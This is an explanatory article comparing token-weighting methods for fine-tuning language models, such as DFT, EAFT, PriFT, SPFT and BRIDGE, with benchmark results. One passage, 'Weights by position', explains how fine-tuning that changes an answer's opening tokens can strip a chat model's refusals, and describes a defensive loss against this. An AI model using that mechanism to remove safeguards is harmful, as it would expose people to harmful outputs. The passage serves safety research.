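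The idea comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose the model samples the next token and gets a reward of 1 only if it draws the demonstrated token $y^*$. It succeeds a fraction $p$ of the time, so the expected gradient is $p\,\nabla\ln p$. Ordinary fine-tuning has the gradient $\nabla \ln p$, which is the same expectation with every success multiplied by $1/p$:

$$\nabla \ln p(y^*) = \sum_v p(v)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[v=y^*]}{p(v)}\,\nabla\ln p(v)$$

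At $p=0.01$, a success is rare and gets a weight of 100. Wu and colleagues regard this factor as a flaw in the reward that ordinary fine-tuning implies. Multiplying by $p$ removes it and leaves the gradient of $p$, so DFT maximises the expected number of tokens the model would draw correctly, given the correct earlier tokens.

The next table shows how strongly each loss pulls up the target's score, the number that the model converts into a probability.

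| Probability of the target | Ordinary loss, $1-p$ | DFT, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Ordinary loss pulls hardest on the least probable target, while DFT pulls hardest at 0.5 and almost ignores a target at 0.01.

Wu and colleagues argue that the factor $1/p$ makes the gradients of improbable tokens excessively large. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't sample, so the probability of success always cancels the factor, and the gradient on the target's score never exceeds 1 in magnitude. DFT's results are therefore a better argument for it than this diagnosis. The researchers trained several models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

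| Model | Untuned | Ordinary loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

Part of this gain may come from testing at a sampling temperature of 1.0. At that setting, each token is drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities, so a long solution has hundreds of chances to include a bad one. DFT reduces that risk by making the model more confident, but so does a lower temperature. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, tested on the same five benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7 and also excluded the least likely tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 33.7 untuned, 33.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 35.9 after DFT. DFT's lead over ordinary loss was 2.1 points, compared with 13.5 in the original experiment. They also used a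 tenth of the training examples and a lower learning rate, so temperature explains only an unknown part of the difference.

### Arbitrary wording or new knowledge

A demonstration is usually one of many acceptable answers. If its writer chose "thus" where the model would have written "so", the model gives the target token a low probability even though it has nothing important to learn from it. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT training were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas.

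Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested a cruder version of the same idea, dropping every target with a probability below 0.2 from the ordinary loss. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised the mathematics average from 17.0 to 32.0. Maximising $p$ directly, which has the same gradient as DFT, gave 32.8. In this case, nearly all of the gain evidently comes from ignoring the least probable tokens, and the exact shape of the weight matters little.

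The objection to DFT is that an improbable token may be exactly what fine-tuning should teach. Wu and colleagues encountered this problem on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. The model scored 31.2% before training, 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.1% after DFT.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, looked for a way to tell the two kinds of low-probability token apart. In biomedical articles, names of genes, drugs and other entities made up 12.5% of scattered low-probability tokens and 60.9% of those in long runs. In worked mathematics solutions, the figures were 3.0% and 3.2%, so a long run of low-probability tokens indicates specialist content only in some kinds of text.

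Balanced Fine-Tuning, a method from Tang and colleagues, weights each token by its probability divided by the average probability in a window of 256 tokens around it, with the weight capped at 1. A token with a probability of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.115 if the average around it is 0.87, but 0.50 if the average is 0.20. The method also gives more weight to whole examples that contain a difficult stretch. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on medical and biological answers and had it predict how drugs change gene activity in five cancer cell lines.

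| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| DFT | 0.49 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.56 |
| Balanced Fine-Tuning | 0.70 |

A control experiment supports their reading of the text. Keeping only the dense runs gave an accuracy of 0.674, compared with 0.571 for a random selection of the same size and 0.508 for the scattered tokens alone. The main scores average repeated answers from one trained model per method, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

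### Weights from the model's uncertainty

A target can have a probability of 0.01 because a hundred continuations are about equally plausible, or because the model is nearly certain of a different one. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a confident conflict. In their illustration, the model expects "ball" and the label reads "truncated icosahedron". Entropy separates the two cases, because it is low in a confident conflict. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) uses it as the weight:

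$$w_t = \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top 20}} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

The sum covers the 20 most probable tokens, and dividing by $\ln 20$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. Twenty equally likely tokens give a weight of 1, four give 0.46, and a model with 97% of its probability on one token gives a weight of about 0.06.

Diao and colleagues first tried masking the tokens that were in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability, which almost eliminated the loss of general ability that fine-tuning otherwise caused. They explain that these confident conflicts produce very large gradients, but the gradients are only moderately larger than those for uncertain predictions with the same target probability $p$. For a target at 0.01, the gradient over all the scores is about 40% longer when one alternative has nearly all the remaining probability than when 99 alternatives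 share it. The direction differs more, because in a conflict almost the whole downward push falls on the one token the model favours, which may be the right token in many other contexts.

The main experiment used 19,000 mathematics problems with correct solutions written by a much larger model. In each pair below, the first number is the mathematics average and the second is the average of MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese test of pronoun reference.

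| Model | Untuned | Ordinary loss | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.8 | 63.5 / 78.1 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

(The paper prints 76.5 for the general score of Qwen3-4B after ordinary training, but the three test scores average 76.8.)

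EAFT came within about a point of ordinary loss in mathematics and kept more general ability on all three models. For Qwen3-4B, nearly all of that advantage comes from the pronoun test, where EAFT scored 83.7 and ordinary loss scored 74.5. DFT did worse than ordinary loss at mathematics on every model, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found. This may be partly because two of the three models here started as "Instruct" versions, while Wu and colleagues mostly started from pretrained models.

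Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, use the same two quantities and reach nearly the opposite rule. Their method, RankTuner, sorts the vocabulary by probability and compares the target's rank $R$ with the expected rank $\mathbb{E}[R]$ of a token drawn from the model:

$$w_t = 2^{\,1/\log_2(\mathbb{E}[R]+1)\;-\;1/\log_2(R+1)}$$

A target that ranks worse than expected gets a weight above 1. If the model is almost certain of a different token, Yu and colleagues treat this as a critical failure that needs more training, whereas EAFT would give the target almost no weight. The right choice depends on whether to trust the model or the demonstration when the two conflict, and neither probability nor entropy is enough to decide that.

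Yu and colleagues also inserted noise tokens into text and measured what share of them each indicator ranked in the top 10% by importance. The share was 55% for an entropy-based indicator, 40% for a probability-based one and 26% for RankTuner. Noise makes the model uncertain about what follows, so high entropy is not a reliable sign that a token is worth learning.

### Anchoring to the pretrained model

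Both DFT and EAFT take their weights from a model that changes during training. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT drifted a long way from the pretrained model on medical questions. Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty for that drift:

$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = L_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{pre}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

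They trained Llama-2 7B on questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, and averaged three medical tests.

| Training | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary loss | 33.4 | 35.7 |
| Ordinary loss with the penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 40.0 |

With 10,000 examples, DFT's probability weight and the anchor's penalty each lowered the score when used alone, but together they raised it 8.7 points above ordinary loss. With 100,000 examples, DFT's score recovered, and adding the anchor raised it by only 1.9 points. On mathematics, where DFT already worked well, the anchor added about one point with 10,000 examples.

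The penalty's gradient is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and grows as they diverge. For a target token whose probability starts at 0.01, DFT's upward pull of $p(1-p)$ balances the anchor's downward pull of $0.05\,(p-0.01)$ at a probability of about 0.95. The model therefore still learns the token, but the anchor limits how confident it becomes.

A small change in the penalty can remove that property. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Writer used ASFT to fine-tune a 744-billion-parameter model on records of tool use. The penalty depends only on the target token. It is $r - 1 - \ln r$, where $r$ is the target's pretrained probability divided by its current one, and its weight is 0.1. If nothing else affected the token, a target that started at a probability of 0.01 would stop rising at about 0.011, and only targets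 that started above 0.025 would keep rising. Tokens share parameters, so real targets need not stall like this, but the formula strongly favours what the model could already do. The developers did want to stay close to the base model. Their published comparison is with the company's previous default model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, use the pretrained model differently. The simplest version of their method keeps DFT's formula but takes the weight from a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning:

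$$w_t = p_{\text{pre}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They argue that DFT is self-reinforcing because a favoured token gets a larger weight, becomes more probable, and so gets a still larger weight. To test this, they sorted the tokens of 64 held-out medical examples into five groups by initial probability. During DFT, probabilities rose close to 1 in the groups that started high and fell towards zero in the group that started lowest.

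Wang and colleagues used the medical set-up of Zhu and colleagues and scored 35.8 when a frozen copy of the model set the token weights. Zhu and colleagues had reported 29.2 for DFT, and both teams got 33.4 with ordinary loss. The frozen copy has to be the original model, because fine-tuning it on as few as 2,000 examples before using it to set the weights lowered the results substantially.

One of their comparisons doesn't fit well with the idea of favouring probable tokens. Training on only the half of the tokens with the lowest pretrained probability gave a score of 35.7, while training on only the half with the highest gave 30.6. On these medical questions, the model learned more from the improbable tokens.

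### Keeping only some of the tokens

A selection rule, such as the 0.2 threshold that Li and colleagues tested, sets every weight to 0 or 1. Token Cleaning (2025) instead estimates how much training on each token would influence the model and drops the uninformative ones. Neither selects among prompt tokens. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, which chooses prompt and completion tokens together.

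The reason for choosing them together is that each choice affects the value of the other. If the loss covers the step $x^2=9$ in a solution, the model needs the fact $x=3$ from the prompt. If the loss covers $2y=10$ instead, it needs a different fact. BRIDGE works in these steps:

1. It briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model to use for scoring.
2. It scores each completion token by how well the token's gradient agrees with the gradient on a validation set, with an adjustment that discourages drift from the original model.
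3. It passes each score back to the prompt tokens in proportion to the attention they receive from that completion token.
4. It selects the best 75% of prompt tokens given the current completion tokens, then the best 75% of completion tokens given those prompt tokens, and repeats this four times.
5. It adjusts the selection so that whole expressions and reasoning steps stay together, and reserves a place for the final answer.

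Training then restarts from the pretrained model. BRIDGE keeps unselected completion tokens as context but excludes them from the loss. It deletes unselected prompt tokens from the input, so the model trains on prompts with gaps, although users will give it complete ones.

The researchers trained three models on 40,000 mathematics examples, with three random seeds each. The first number in each pair is accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the second is the average score on four tests of other abilities.

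| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 45.5 | 4.3 / 50.3 | 40.1 / 60.5 |
| All tokens | 16.7 / 40.8 | 22.9 / 44.5 | 49.4 / 60.3 |
| Random selection | 11.3 / 45.3 | 18.0 / 45.8 | 45.8 / 58.9 |
| Token Cleaning | 14.2 / 45.2 | 21.7 / 49.9 | 48.1 / 58.9 |
| BRIDGE | 16.0 / 46.7 | 24.1 / 52.1 | 50.4 / 60.9 |

On Llama, random selection preserved general ability as well as Token Cleaning did, so much of that benefit probably comes from learning less of the new task. BRIDGE is more convincing because it kept the general ability and most or all of the mathematics gain. Coordinating the selection of prompt and completion tokens made a modest contribution, adding 0.3 points on MATH over selecting them independently when the method kept 90% of the tokens and 1.7 points when it kept half. Scoring takes more compute than the shorter prompts save, so the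 total was 3.6 GPU-hours, compared with 2.3 for ordinary training.

### Weights by position

In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a chat model's refusals depend largely on the first few tokens of its answer. A model that opens with "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, so fine-tuning that changes the opening can undo the refusal. Their loss keeps the probabilities of the first few completion tokens close to those of the original model and constrains later tokens less. Each token starts with full weight, which falls as the token's probability rises above its original value. The weight falls faster at early positions. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, models trained with this loss complied with far fewer harmful requests than models trained with ordinary loss. Models trained with this loss also still learned harmless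 tasks.

Probability weights might have a similar effect, even though they don't depend on position. If a chat model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 after a harmful request, DFT shrinks the gradient towards that opening by a factor of 100. The scores above for mathematics, medicine and general knowledge don't measure refusals, so they can't confirm this.

Token position is also a poor guide when completions are very short. A one-letter answer consists entirely of early tokens, so a constraint on the first few positions would constrain the whole answer. A developer could limit the constraint to examples with long answers, or test whether the model can still learn to correct its choice of letter.

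### Progressive sharpening

Hu and colleagues give the most precise objection to DFT. Suppose that in some context 60% of the demonstrations continue with "so" and 40% with "thus". Ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. DFT instead maximises the expected probability of the demonstrated word. This probability is 0.52 for a model that copies the proportions and 0.60 for one that always writes "so", which is DFT's optimum.

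Hu and colleagues prove a general version. If every update fully fits the data under the weights current at that moment, the distribution after $k$ updates is

$$p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)\,q(v)^k$$

where $q$ is the distribution in the data and $p_0$ is the initial model. Starting from equal probabilities, "so" reaches 60% after one such update, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Real updates are far smaller than the proof assumes, and most long contexts occur only once in a dataset. The result predicts the direction of the change, then, but not its speed. The researchers also measured the change during training and found that DFT reduced entropy sharply and moved the model much farther from its starting point than ordinary loss did.

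With frozen weights, the optimum is proportional to $q(v)$ times the pretrained probability and stays there. If the pretrained model gave the two words equal probability, PriFT would stop at 60 to 40. Hu and colleagues go one step further and let the frozen model see the correct final answer $c$ when it sets the weights:

$$w_t = p_{\text{pre}}(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT) gives a token a larger weight than PriFT would if the token makes the correct answer more likely. The model being trained never sees $c$ in its prompt. SPFT needs data with a known outcome, such as the numerical answer to a mathematics problem.

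The next table compares the methods after training on 10,000 mathematics examples. The first number in each pair is average accuracy, and the second is pass@8.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 / 61.1 | 42.7 / 63.3 |
| Ordinary loss | 33.9 / 57.5 | 36.4 / 56.3 |
| DFT | 35.9 / 49.8 | 42.1 / 58.5 |
| ASFT | 36.5 / 56.0 | 43.8 / 58.7 |
| PriFT | 38.7 / 59.8 | 48.6 / 66.0 |
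| SPFT | 42.7 / 64.7 | 47.8 / 64.9 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT raised average accuracy above the untuned model's but lowered the share of problems solved in eight attempts by 11 points, which is the expected drawback of sharpening. The drawback is not universal, since DFT beat ordinary loss on both measures on Qwen3-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning had lowered that model's accuracy by 6 points, and DFT mostly avoided this drop but did not improve on the untuned model. The frozen-weight methods did better than DFT on both models. When Hu and colleagues let SPFT's weights change with the model, the average for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 32.9 to 29.8, which also favours frozen weights.

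### What a positive weight cannot do

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, September 2026) identifies a limit shared by DFT, EAFT and selection rules. Their weights are never negative, so they can shrink or enlarge the pull towards a demonstrated token but can't reverse it. If a demonstration contains a wrong step, the best such a rule can do is ignore it. The paper restricts this claim to a token's direct effect on its own scores, because training on other tokens changes the same parameters.

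Its alternative, SCALE, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and stores what the model learned in added weights. It then freezes both the original and added weights and trains small gates that set how strongly the learned change applies to each token in each part of the network. A gate can apply the change in reverse or at more than full strength. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCALE averaged 43.6 on mathematics benchmarks, 6.1 points more than DFT.

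A weakness of SCALE is that its gates learn by lowering the entropy of the model's predictions, which makes the model more confident whether or not it is right. In the paper's analysis of a two-option case, the gates strengthen helpful changes only if the model already leans towards the correct option, and do the opposite if it leans towards the wrong one.

### How much the base model already knows

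The conflicting results for DFT become easier to understand when the data are sorted by how familiar they were to the model. Li, Qiu and colleagues studied a family of losses whose pull on the target's score is

$$p^{\alpha}(1-p)$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the ordinary loss, and $\alpha=1$ gives DFT's gradient. The training signal is strongest at $p = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so a larger $\alpha$ concentrates training on tokens the model already predicts well. The paper compares the two settings on three kinds of data and measures familiarity by the average probability the model gave the training answers before fine-tuning. The puzzles in the last row use words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

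| Data | Average probability beforehand | Model | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 0.8 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical reasoning | about 0.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Character puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Favouring probable tokens helped a great deal on mathematics, which makes up a large part of many pretraining corpora. It made little difference on medicine and prevented the model from learning the puzzles at all, where the similarity between its output and the correct answer fell from 45 to 10, well below the untuned model's. The best exponent for the puzzles was 0.1, the lowest the researchers tried in that comparison. With that exponent, a token with $p=0.01$ keeps 63% of its ordinary weight, compared with 1% under DFT.

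Familiarity depends on the model as well as the subject. In general instruction tuning, Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 14 billion parameters on the same data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the smallest model did better with ordinary loss and the largest with $\alpha=1$. A developer can therefore measure the average probability of the completions before choosing a rule, but the average can mislead when completions are short. If the answer token has a probability of 0.01 and the end token 0.9, the average is 0.46, which suggests moderate familiarity even though the model has the answer wrong.

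### A one-letter answer the model gets wrong

The table gives the pull on B's score at the start of training for a four-option question whose answer is B. In one case the model is confidently wrong, with probabilities of 0.97 for C, 0.015 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.005 for D. In the other, it gives each option a probability of 0.25. The end token has a probability of 0.9 in both cases.

| Rule | Confidently wrong | Guessing evenly |
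|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| DFT, ASFT or PriFT | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| Mask targets below 0.2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Balanced Fine-Tuning, token weight only | 0.022 | 0.33 |
| EAFT | 0.055 | 0.35 |
| RankTuner | 1.37 | depends on how ties are ranked |

All but one of the special weighting rules nearly remove the training signal from the confident mistake. Balanced Fine-Tuning doesn't restore the letter's training signal, because the easily predicted end token next to it makes the letter look like an isolated outlier.

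Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, interpret these weights as changes to the training target. A weight of $w$ gives the same gradient as ordinary training towards a mixed target, made of $w$ parts the demonstrated token and $1-w$ parts the model's own current prediction. With DFT's weight of 0.01, the mixed target gives B a probability of 0.02 and C a probability of 0.96. Although B is the demonstrated token, the model is trained only to raise its probability from 1% to 2%. Xie and colleagues propose replacing the model's own prediction in the target with that of a stronger teacher model, so that a small weight still leaves some correction.

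The rule also changes which examples dominate a batch. Under ordinary loss, the letter the model gets confidently wrong has about ten times the pull of a correct letter that the model already gives a probability of 0.9. Under DFT, the letter it gets right has nine times the pull of the one it gets wrong. In a simplified case where plain gradient descent adjusts only the odds of B, raising B from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as much training with DFT as with ordinary loss. PriFT takes 100 times as much as ordinary loss because its weight stays at 0.01. Adam would cancel most of this delay if every target had the same low weight, but not in a batch that also contains easy letters and end tokens.

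Two of the methods avoid the problem when the developer knows which token is the answer. BRIDGE reserves a place for the final answer in its selection. SPFT shows the frozen model the correct answer before setting the weights, so B should get a weight near 1, about the same as in ordinary loss.

The main argument for ignoring improbable tokens is weak here, because B and C are not two wordings of the same answer. A better reason to reduce the label's weight when the model gives high probability to a different answer is that the label may be wrong. Before choosing a rule, a developer can check this by reading the examples where the untuned model gives the highest probability to an answer that differs from the answer key.
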